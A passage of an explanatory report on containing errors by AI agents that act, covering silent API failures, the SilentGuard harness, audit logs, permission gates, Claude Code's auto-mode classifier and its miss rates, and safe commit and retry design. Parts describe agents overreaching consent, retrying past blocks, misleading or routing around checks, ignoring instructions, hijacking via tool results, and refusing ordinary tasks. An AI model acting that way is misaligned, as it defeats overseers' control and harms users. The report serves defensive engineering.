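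The error rate may not stay constant either. Anthropic's routing fault became 20 times as common after a supposedly routine change. For decisions such as credit and medical triage, Bajaj proposes a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting for more. The office's update would exceed that limit on its first day, with five failures per 1,000 requests. But the calculation includes only observed failures, so the office would appear to have none until the first complaint or audit finding.

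### When the monitor fails

Wu found that silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long to notice as to repair, sometimes because the monitoring itself was faulty. Of the system's 827 checks, 67 had passed for months without testing anything, because the program read the wrong field for their code and ran an empty instruction. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing an error that a new check should have caught.

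In another incident, the gateway that carried the assistant's messages was down for nine hours, and three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter suppressed one, another only wrote a warning to a log, and the third, a restart script, reported success without checking that the gateway was working. Wu now requires alarms to travel by a route that does not depend on the component they monitor. In the office, an alarm about the payment service should not rely on that service for delivery.

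### SilentGuard: a check the model cannot overrule

A monitor may detect an error in time and still not prevent the wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, by researchers at Virginia Tech and Genentech, tested this with SilentGuard, a system that checks the results tools return to an agent, especially counts.

The main check is an identity that holds for any service that applies its filters correctly. If A and B are two conditions, and N is the number of records that meet them:

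**N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)**

Suppose an agent asks how many of the day's invoices are above €1,000 and come from new suppliers. The right answer is 12. To check the response, the harness also requests the number above €1,000 from existing suppliers, which is 288, and the number from all suppliers, which is 300. The first two counts should add up to the third. If the service ignores the supplier condition, it returns 300 for all three queries, so the first two add up to 600 instead of 300. The harness needs the extra queries because the first response would look normal on its own. It repeats the test for each condition in the query.

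When a count fails the check, the harness resends the original request. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the response and tells the agent not to guess. The agent can try another query, but the harness rejects any number that hasn't passed the check. After two rejections, the harness itself answers that the count cannot be determined.

Silent faults of this kind are common in real services. The researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 answered at least one without returning an error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225. Some services also ignored a misspelled value or returned fewer records than requested.

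The researchers then gave seven open-weight models counting tasks on a simulated catalogue of 400 records, with six types of silent fault:

| What the harness did | Wrong answers when there was a fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Allowed the answer "cannot be determined", without a check | 73.3% |
| Ran the check and warned the model | 70.1% |
| Ran the check, warned the model and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
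| Ran the check and withheld the value | 1.7% |

Allowing a model to abstain made almost no difference without the check, because a wrong count looks like a right one. An AI judge that saw only the original results also made almost no difference. Even when the harness blocked every answer the judge rejected, 70.8% were wrong. When the judge could also see the results of the extra queries, blocking reduced this to 6.1%.

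**Permission to abstain.** With a warning, the models' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the models usually gave a count anyway. Explicitly allowing them to say that the count could not be determined cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%.

**Enforcement.** The 18.2% error rate is an average across models that ranged from never wrong to wrong 59% of the time. When the harness withheld the value, no model was wrong more than 4% of the time. An operator who withholds the value therefore has less reason to worry that a new model will ignore warnings.

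The check also worked on newer models. Three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without it and 0.5% with it. A warning alone reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 89.4% to 11.3%, but it had a much smaller effect on the other two models. Asking the models to run the check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%, but it also reduced correct answers on tasks with no fault from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models refused to answer most of those tasks.

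SilentGuard reduces errors by abstaining and does not recover the right answer. When a fault was present, the open-weight models with SilentGuard reported that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs and answered correctly in only 2.4%, down from 16.4% without it. Accuracy on tasks with no fault remained at 84.9%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, the models would answer 90% of all tasks without SilentGuard, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. This trade-off is worthwhile if a missing answer means paying a supplier a day late.

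Trying to supply the missing answer was riskier. A version that recalculated the count by another route released 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks that tested six types of fault it was not designed for, and it marked 49 of those counts as verified. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts in the same tasks, all from faults its check could not detect. Sending every request twice did not help with persistent faults either, and it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

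Recovery is easier if the harness rejects a bad request before sending it. In tests on nine real APIs, models received instructions with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all the benefit came from checking the name against the service's published list, because an agent that learns a name is invalid can look for the right one.

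A service that makes the same mistake consistently can still satisfy the count identity. The check also can't detect when the agent has left out a condition. The experiments tested reading data, not changing it. The researchers list one possible check on changes, reading a record back after writing it, but they haven't tested it. For the office, the results support withholding a supplier's details when a lookup fails a check, but they don't show that SilentGuard would stop a wrong payment.

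### What the action log must hold

By the time the audit finds the faulty update, the office may already have sent 5,000 payments, about 25 of them to the wrong accounts. To find those 25 and request the money back, it needs a record of what it sent and why. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "payment made" without the account number records only that the action happened.

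The log for the €4,800 payment should hold:

| What to record | Entry for this payment | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | €4,800, the payee's name and the full account number | Payment service |
| A shared identifier | One number that links the invoice, the proposal and the payment | Payment service |
| What the model received and returned | The scanned invoice, both accounts and their scores | Harness |
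| Versions | The model, its instructions, the harness and the payment rules in force | Harness |
| Authority | The key that signed the file, what it permits and any person's approval | Signing system |
| Results of checks | "Name check unavailable", not an empty field | Payment service |
| Earlier attempts | Retries, refusals and any override | Harness |
| The effect | The account and amount that the bank accepted, with the time | Bank |

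Seeing an agent's earlier attempts can change how an investigator interprets the final one. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the text and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent was working normally or had found a way around the policy.

If each entry identifies the model version, staff can limit their search to payments processed since the update and compare the accounts with the supplier record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends also recording the harness version and the credential's permissions, while keeping as little personal data as the purpose allows. These measures can add little delay. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and keeping a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

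The component that takes an action should not be the only one that records it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains that digital signatures can show who supplied the log entries, and that linking each entry to the previous one can reveal later changes if an outside party holds a copy of the links. Neither method can reveal an action that nobody recorded. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a log kept outside an agent's harness revealed all 28 omissions and inventions in the log that the harness kept about itself, while linking the entries revealed none of them.

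Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging. According to Zhao, the duty applies from December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system that pays supplier invoices probably isn't covered. Zhao notes that even where the duty applies, Article 12 does not say which records are needed to answer a particular question, so an organisation has to decide that in advance.

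The office can use the bank's record as its second log if staff compare the two in both directions. If an entry in the office's log has no matching payment at the bank, a supplier may not have been paid. If the bank shows a payment that the office never logged, something else, such as the contractor's test copy of the payment service, is using the signing key.

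## Separating the model from the power to act

The bank's record would show payments from the contractor's test copy only after the money had gone. If the test copy had never held the signing key, it couldn't have made those payments. Likewise, however badly a model errs, it can't move money unless it holds a credential or something else acts on its output.

In the resulting architecture, the model only proposes actions, another component holds the authority to carry them out, and a gate between the two decides which proposals go through. The invoice office already separates the model from the authority, since only the payment service holds the signing key. But the payment service signs whatever the model proposes, so the separation achieves nothing until there is a gate that can refuse a proposal.

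These are the main ways to limit what a model can do, from strongest to weakest. Most real systems combine several.

| Arrangement | What stops a harmful action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Someone else makes the decision independently | The labour that the model was meant to save |
| Narrow credentials | The receiving system refuses anything outside the credential's scope | Setting up and maintaining a credential for each job |
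| Fixed limits in ordinary code | A program refuses commands outside set bounds | Legitimate exceptions that staff must handle |
| Independent checker | A separate system compares the action with its own evidence | A second source of data or set of equipment |
| Second model as checker | Another model judges the action | Computing time, false alarms and misses |
| Instructions in a prompt | The model follows them | Almost nothing |

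### No authority at all

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design that splits an agent into two processes. The process that runs the model has no access to files, the network or the command line, and can only send proposals through one narrow interface. The other process can carry out actions, but it takes no part in the conversation and does no planning. An attacker who gains complete control of the model can therefore only make proposals.

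OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, works in a similar way. One process with few privileges handles traffic from the network, where an attack is most likely, while a separate monitor controls who may log in. An attacker who breaks into the exposed process does not gain the monitor's powers.

Parallax's gate checks a proposed action in up to four stages: fixed rules, a pattern-matching program with a small classifier, a separate language model, and a person. The fixed rules settle most cases. If any check crashes or the person doesn't answer within five minutes, the gate refuses the action. Fokou tested the gate by sending harmful requests straight to it, as if an attacker already controlled the model that proposes actions. The gate blocked nearly all of them, though Fokou designed both the gate and the tests.

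A model in Parallax still has some indirect authority, because any proposal that passes the gate goes ahead. To remove that authority, clerks would have to choose each account from the invoice themselves and use the model's proposal only for comparison. At one minute per invoice, that would take 33 hours a day, or more than four full-time clerks. The clerks would also need information that did not come from the model. As Fokou notes, separating the processes does not prevent an agent from persuading a user to take a harmful action by hand.

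### Narrowly scoped credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a component holds only the authority its job requires. PocketOS's token broke that principle because it was created to manage web addresses but could also delete volumes. A narrow credential works even if the model is wrong about what it can do, because the system that receives the request rejects any action the credential doesn't allow.

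Delegation makes this harder. A program with broad authority may use it on behalf of someone who has less, a problem that security engineers call the confused deputy. For example, a clerk with a €10,000 payment limit might ask an agent to pay €30,000, and the agent might do so with the finance department's credential. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that authority should never grow as people and agents pass it on. An agent could then do only what everyone in the chain may do. If the clerk may pay any supplier up to €10,000 and the agent may pay only stationery suppliers, up to €50,000, the agent can pay stationery suppliers up to €10,000 on the clerk's behalf.

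Tallam's trial version, written in ordinary code, checked such a chain in less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with a working agent.

The larger drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem for sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Each new capability needs configuring, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation. People tend to respond by loosening the limits. Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had created rules that let it run almost any command without asking, because this was convenient. An organisation that relies on narrow credentials should therefore check periodically whether they are still narrow.

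### Fixed limits in ordinary code

A credential allows every command within its scope, including the most harmful one. A program can impose further limits, such as refusing any payment above €10,000 or any payment to an account missing from the supplier record. It applies its rules the same way every time, staff can read and test them, and a persuasive explanation from the model doesn't change the result.

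ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems, describes this arrangement as a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within a safe range. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict the AI so much that the system ends up behaving like the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI. The infusion pump that accepts anything up to 10 millilitres an hour has the opposite problem, because its limit is too loose to stop a rate of 9 for a patient who should have 2. A nurse could set a limit of 2.5 for that patient, but would then have done most of the work of choosing the rate, which is the model's job.

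Limits on a single command are also not enough for anything with momentum. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40). If the gate only checks that the car isn't touching anything now, it may approve a command that makes a crash unavoidable two seconds later. The gate has to check whether the car could still stop safely after carrying out the command.

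### Independent checkers in plants and aircraft

Chemical plants have long separated control from protection. Suppose a control system keeps a tank at 5 bar by adjusting the flow into it. A safety instrumented system has its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve. If the pressure reaches 8 bar, the safety system closes its valve regardless of the control system's commands. The standards catalogue Genorma lists IEC 61511, a series on these systems for the process industry.

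The separate sensor matters as much as the separate logic. If the control system's sensor sticks at 5 bar, the control system will keep filling the tank, but the safety system's sensor will still register the rise in pressure. If the two systems shared a sensor, both would receive the same false reading and neither would stop the filling. This protection requires duplicate equipment and causes occasional needless shutdowns. It also requires regular tests, because a fault in a valve that rarely moves can go unnoticed for years.

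The simplex architecture applies the same idea to software. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. For each command:

1. The complex controller proposes what to do next.
2. A switching program calculates the state the machine would then be in.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state, the command goes ahead.
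4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Suppose the car is 70 metres from an obstacle and the complex controller proposes holding its speed for another second. That would leave 50 metres, which is more than the 40 it needs to stop, so the switching program allows the command. One second later, the same proposal would leave only 30 metres, so the simple controller brakes instead. The switching program only has to check whether a safe stop would remain possible, which is much easier than judging whether the complex controller's plan is good.

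*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) points out that engineers must verify the switching program as well as the simple controller. Both depend on correct assumptions about the machine. If worn brakes halve the car's deceleration, it needs 80 metres to stop, and the switch at 50 metres comes too late. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the Boeing 777 backs up a sophisticated new flight controller with an older one derived from the 747.

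In the related doer-checker pattern, one component acts and the other can only refuse its actions or shut it down. This is simpler than simplex because it needs no second controller, but it suits only systems where doing nothing is safe. The invoice office can usually delay a payment for a day, whereas a car on a motorway can't safely stop receiving commands. In the office, the comparison with a supplier record that the model cannot change would be the independent checker, provided the comparison could block a payment.

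### A second model as checker: Claude Code

Some actions are too varied for fixed rules. A coding agent might write a new program and run it, and no list of forbidden commands could cover everything the program might do. A second model can judge such an action, but it will also make errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system that should operate only in good weather. If the system relies on a learned component to recognise fog, that component's mistakes can let the system operate in fog.

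Anthropic has published error rates for a checker of this kind. Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions, sorting actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions the user has chosen always to allow. Auto mode suspends the rules it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
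- **Tier 2** covers changes to files within the project. These go ahead without a check because the user can review them through version control.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. A classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, must allow each of these actions before it happens.

The first two tiers grade actions much as a reversibility registry does, so the actions that reach the classifier are those that could do lasting harm. Its instructions contain more than 20 blocking rules, including rules against mass deletion, sending internal data outside and searching credential stores for working credentials. They also require it to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the program does.

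The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This second stage is slower and more expensive, but it runs only on the actions that the first stage flagged.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. The agent could otherwise mislead the classifier, for instance by writing that the user had already approved a deletion. Tool results can contain text from strangers, including instructions meant to hijack the agent. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on real cases of overreach. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions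 that users had plainly asked for.

This choice makes silent failures harder to detect. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish whether the agent found it in a database or made it up. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against hijacking.

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
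|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, in 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, in 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, which makes the tool much more pleasant to use. But it does this by allowing some actions that the first stage would have blocked, and a few of those are harmful. An organisation where harmful actions would do more damage could use the first stage alone and accept about 20 times as many false alarms.

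The 17% figure matters more, but it is uncertain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so that stage may do worse on new ones.

A blocked agent can also try again. Auto mode instructs it to look for a safer approach rather than work around the block, and hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If no user is available, it ends the session. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, since the agent usually finds another way. But retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If an agent made three independent attempts at the same harmful action, each with a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least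 one succeeded would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the figure could be lower, but a miss rate for single actions understates the risk from a persistent agent.

### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier treated the request as permission, although the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

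The command itself shows that a force-push is dangerous, but whether the user agreed to it depends on what they meant by a vague phrase. The classifier can't block all dangerous actions, because it has to allow those the user has asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that helped enough to justify the other errors it caused.

Delegation makes consent even harder to judge. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does appears to have the user's approval. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the task is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the user's request.

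An organisation can avoid some of this difficulty by recording consent in a form that ordinary software can check. A classifier has to guess what the clerk has authorised by writing "Sort out the stationery invoice", but if the approval specifies €4,800, one account number and today's date, a program can refuse any payment that differs from it. This is practical for payments, which have a few fixed fields, but much less so for open-ended programming.

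Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, and says it does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. If the office used a checker with the same miss rate, nearly two of the ten wrong payments caused by its faulty update would still go out each day.

### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model what not to do. This can work well against ordinary mistakes. For example, Sethi and colleagues prevented most dishonest answers by adding a one-line declaration to a prompt. But nothing enforces an instruction if the model ignores it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

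Fokou gives three main reasons for not relying on instructions. A model processes its rules and the material it reads in the same way, so text in an invoice or a web page can compete with the rules. Long conversations can also gradually weaken the rules' effect. And where one model's output becomes another's input, a malicious instruction that gets past the first model can spread to the rest. Fokou also argues that instructions provide no protection at all once an attacker controls the model. That is true by definition, but most failures in the invoice office would be mistakes, not attacks, and instructions may make them less frequent. Instructions are therefore a sensible addition to a gate, but they should not replace it.

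### When two checks share a cause

Every check misses something, but a second check can catch some of what the first missed. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong payments, and either can block a payment. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of the wrong payments that got past the first, so together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a scan on which the supplier's account number is too faint to read. That cause defeats both checks on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of wrong payments. Each check misses another 9% for unrelated reasons, and those misses coincide on 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81%. In total, both checks miss about 1.8% of wrong payments, nearly twice the figure for independent checks.

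| Share of misses with a common cause | Wrong payments that pass both checks | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 |
| A tenth | 1.8% | 18 |
| Half | 5.3% | 53 |
| All | 10% | 100 |

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't solve this. A third independent check would reduce the misses from 1% to 0.1%. But if the added checks also fail on the faint scans, at least 1% will still get through, however many the office adds. The office would do better to compare the account with a source that doesn't involve the scan.

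TR 5469 recommends making redundant AI components differ in as many ways as possible, including the teams that build them, their training data, their sensors and the type of AI. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, a monitor that uses AI also requires an argument that it is sufficiently independent of the system it monitors. In Claude Code, the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may well share some blind spots. Hiding the agent's explanations removes one way for an error to spread from one to the other, but it doesn't remove any weakness they both acquired from similar training.

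Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that either check can block an action on its own. Claude Code's classifier blocks an action only if both stages decide to block it, so adding the second stage raised the miss rate. Anyone assessing a system should first find out whether the second check can stop an action that the first allowed, or only release one that the first stopped.

### Standards for AI in functional safety

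Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers systems for preventing injury, environmental damage and sometimes equipment damage. Its general standard, the IEC 61508 series, assumes that engineers write a specification and build to it. A model that learns from data fits that assumption poorly, and some functional-safety standards forbid AI altogether.

TR 5469, which dates from 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much influence the AI has on a safety function, such as the plant's automatic shut-off:

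| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Runs in the safety system without making such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers to develop the safety system but does not run in it |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of sufficient separation |

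It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III.

At level D, however, engineers can use the existing approach to risk with any class of AI. This is a strong practical argument for separation, because engineers can now verify a simple shut-off system but not a large neural network. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) similarly argues that, in cars, a separate monitor that detects an AI component's failure and triggers a safe state can meet the safety goals of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, even if the component fails silently. The argument depends on how well the monitor detects those failures.

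Level D is harder to achieve than it may seem, because the report gives level C to an AI system that changes how often the safety system has to act. The invoice model would do this to a check that misses 2% of wrong accounts. With ten wrong accounts a day, the check would let through an average of 0.2, but if a worse model produced 100 a day, the same check would let through an average of two.

TR 5469 offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, to build on it. The British standards body BSI says existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as requirements, including those for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and Part 2 as guidance.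 Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

Carmakers also have ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. According to IEC's summary of the changes, the draft third edition of one part of IEC 61508 adds requirements on common causes. None of these documents is meant for an office that pays invoices, but the office can borrow the usage levels to ask how much its checks still depend on the model.

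### Errors in the checker's rules

A common objection to separation is that it only moves the error from the model to the checker's rules, because somebody has to specify what the checker should refuse and may get them wrong.

The invoice office could easily make such a mistake. Suppose the payment service may pay only accounts in the supplier record. If the office sometimes hires the delivery company itself, that company's account is in the record and the €4,800 payment passes. A stricter rule would require the account to belong to the supplier named on the invoice, but the payment would still pass if the model provided that name and mistook the delivery company for the supplier. The office needs to get the supplier's name from another source, such as the purchase order that a member of staff created before the invoice arrived.

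The objection is therefore correct, but moving the error can still be worthwhile. The final rule fits in one sentence, and staff can test it on a list of awkward cases. Nobody could test everything a model has learned that way. However, a mistake in a rule affects every payment the rule applies to, whereas a model's mistakes may be scattered.

The office gains more if it can describe the harm in terms that software can check. Software can easily compare account numbers. But the National Academies report points out that nobody knows how to write a precise definition of a car in an image, so a rule against hitting cars depends on a learned component to find them. Anthropic had the same difficulty with consent in Claude Code, where it could describe dangerous commands much more easily than it could define what counts as permission.

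The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results. In the office, one employee might write that the account must be in the supplier record, while another writes that it must belong to the supplier on the purchase order. Comparing the two would lead them to the case of the delivery company's account before it came up in the payment service. But people who work in the same office can overlook the same case as easily as two models can, so if both employees forgot that some invoices arrive without a purchase order, the comparison would not reveal the omission.

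## Holding actions back and choosing a safe state

Even when two employees write their rules separately, both can forget the invoices that have no purchase order, so some wrong payments will pass every gate. A clerk can fix a wrong payment in seconds if it is still waiting when someone notices the error. The office therefore gains from postponing the commit point, as long as it also decides what happens to a waiting payment when nobody knows whether it is right.

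### Ways to postpone the commit point

| Method | How it works | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The model writes an email or order, and someone else sends it | The sender stops reading the drafts |
| Soft deletion | The system hides a record now and erases it later | The waiting period ends, or another route erases at once |
| Outbox | Software stores outgoing messages and payments until a set condition holds | A tool sends something by another route |
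| Delayed release | The action goes ahead at a set time unless someone cancels it | Nobody looks before then |
| Small first batch | The system handles a few cases, and someone checks them before the rest | The harm takes longer to appear than the pause lasts |
| Cap | Software halts when the number, value or rate of actions passes a limit | The errors stay below the limit |

A delay is only useful if somebody finds the error in time. A company that loses its live database notices within minutes, so Railway's 48 hours before erasure should usually be enough. The six-hour wait on the stationery invoice doesn't help, because the wrong account looks normal throughout. Delaying some actions also causes harm, as when someone has to wait two days to cancel a stolen password.

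Small first batches catch mainly large faults. If a model update makes 0.5% of accounts wrong, a trial batch of 50 payments has a 22% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). If the update makes 10% wrong, the chance is over 99%. The office would also have to compare those 50 accounts with the supplier record before releasing the rest, because suppliers take weeks to complain.

A cap on actions limits the loss from a fault that nobody has diagnosed. It has to count actions by every route. A daily limit inside the payment service would not apply to the contractor's test copy, which holds the same signing key. Once the cap is reached, it should also keep blocking actions until someone has looked for the cause. If the software resets the cap after ten minutes, the fault continues at a slower rate.

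### Cordon: nothing leaves until the whole task passes

*Cordon* extends Gray's rule for real actions to everything an agent does in one task:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a private copy of its files. If it tries to send a message or change something in an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the changed files, the waiting requests and the agent's permissions together, along with a record of which earlier results each one came from.
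3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the approved requests. Otherwise it discards the copy and cancels the requests.

Cordon checks the whole task because harmless steps can combine into a harmful one. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that looks for the exact key could miss it in a summary, but Cordon records that the message came from the logs. Cordon can also stop a clean-up command that stays inside its permitted folder but deletes more files than a set limit allows.

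In tests on 45 risky tasks, an agent without Cordon committed the harmful effect every time. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards, whereas Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar ones. With Cordon, average task time rose modestly, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when every approval request was granted, and success on ordinary tasks did not fall.

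Cordon can release its outbox only one item at a time. If it crashes halfway, only some of the messages will have been sent. After a restart, it does not resend anything it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Cordon also can't hold back the effects of a tool that bypasses it.

Some tasks can't wait for a final check. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and has to send an offer to learn how the other side will respond.

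A held action can also become wrong while it waits. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that prepares an order using a supplier's certificate and a manager's approval, either of which may lapse before the order goes through. The paper's prototype rechecks both at the commit and prevents them from changing until the commit is complete, which added an average of 3.22 milliseconds. In the invoice office, an invoice might pass its checks at 10:00 before the supplier cancels it at 14:00. The payment service should therefore repeat the checks just before it signs the file.

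### Sagas, and why compensation fails

When a task has to commit in stages, engineers can organise it as a saga, an idea that database researchers published in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if the software has booked a flight and a hotel for a trip but no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

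*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts this for agents, which choose their steps as they go. The RAC software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally works back through the log, compensating for earlier calls. Each compensation needs the right details, such as the reference number for the flight to be cancelled. A developer can specify which compensation goes with each action, or a language model can guess.

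In the hardest test of RAC, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and failed in all three with the more capable GPT-5.4. Those are very few runs, but they suggest that a stronger model doesn't make compensation reliable.

RAC also has an unsafe default. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating an unclassified tool as irreversible is better, because a missing compensation may mean that none exists.

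Compensation can fail even when every tool works. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the trip over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. It could have avoided the loss by booking the hotel first and checking the total before booking the flight. In general, an irreversible step should come after every step that might fail.

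Other people may also have already responded to the first action. If a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has bought materials to fulfil it, the supplier still has the materials, and no compensating action within the company's own software can undo that purchase.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

At 15:58, the payment service sends its file to the bank, and the connection drops before a receipt arrives. The bank may never have received the file. It may have accepted the file and lost only the receipt, or the file may still be on its way. The payment service sees the same timeout in all three cases. The table shows how many times each supplier would receive its money:

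| What the payment service does next | File never arrived | Only the receipt was lost | File still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends a new file | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Checks the bank's record, then sends a new file if it finds nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends the same file with the same identifier, and the bank ignores repeats | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Requesting a refund without knowing whether the payment went through is no safer. Trofimov and Novikov point out that if the payment never happened, a successful refund gives the office money it was never owed.

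Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated tasks to test how agents handle such cases. In the main experiment, the agents were instructed to perform every action exactly once. When only the receipt was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and took that as proof of failure. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of cases, because the agents received no error and so had no reason to check.

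Even careful checking cannot remove this problem. To complete a task when a request is lost, an agent must eventually resend the request, say after ten minutes. If the original request is not lost but takes 20 minutes, the agent observes the same things for the first ten, so it resends and the action happens twice. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of tasks right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right.

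**Request identifiers.** The usual remedy, which resembles Gray's numbered log entries, is for the sender to repeat the same identifier on every retry and for the receiving service to carry out only one request with that identifier. When software attached the identifiers automatically, 94% of tasks came out right under the same long delays, in an average of 1.5 minutes. None of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent had sent the first request without an identifier or changed it for the retry, such as by adding "-retry1". The harness should therefore create the identifier and keep it fixed.

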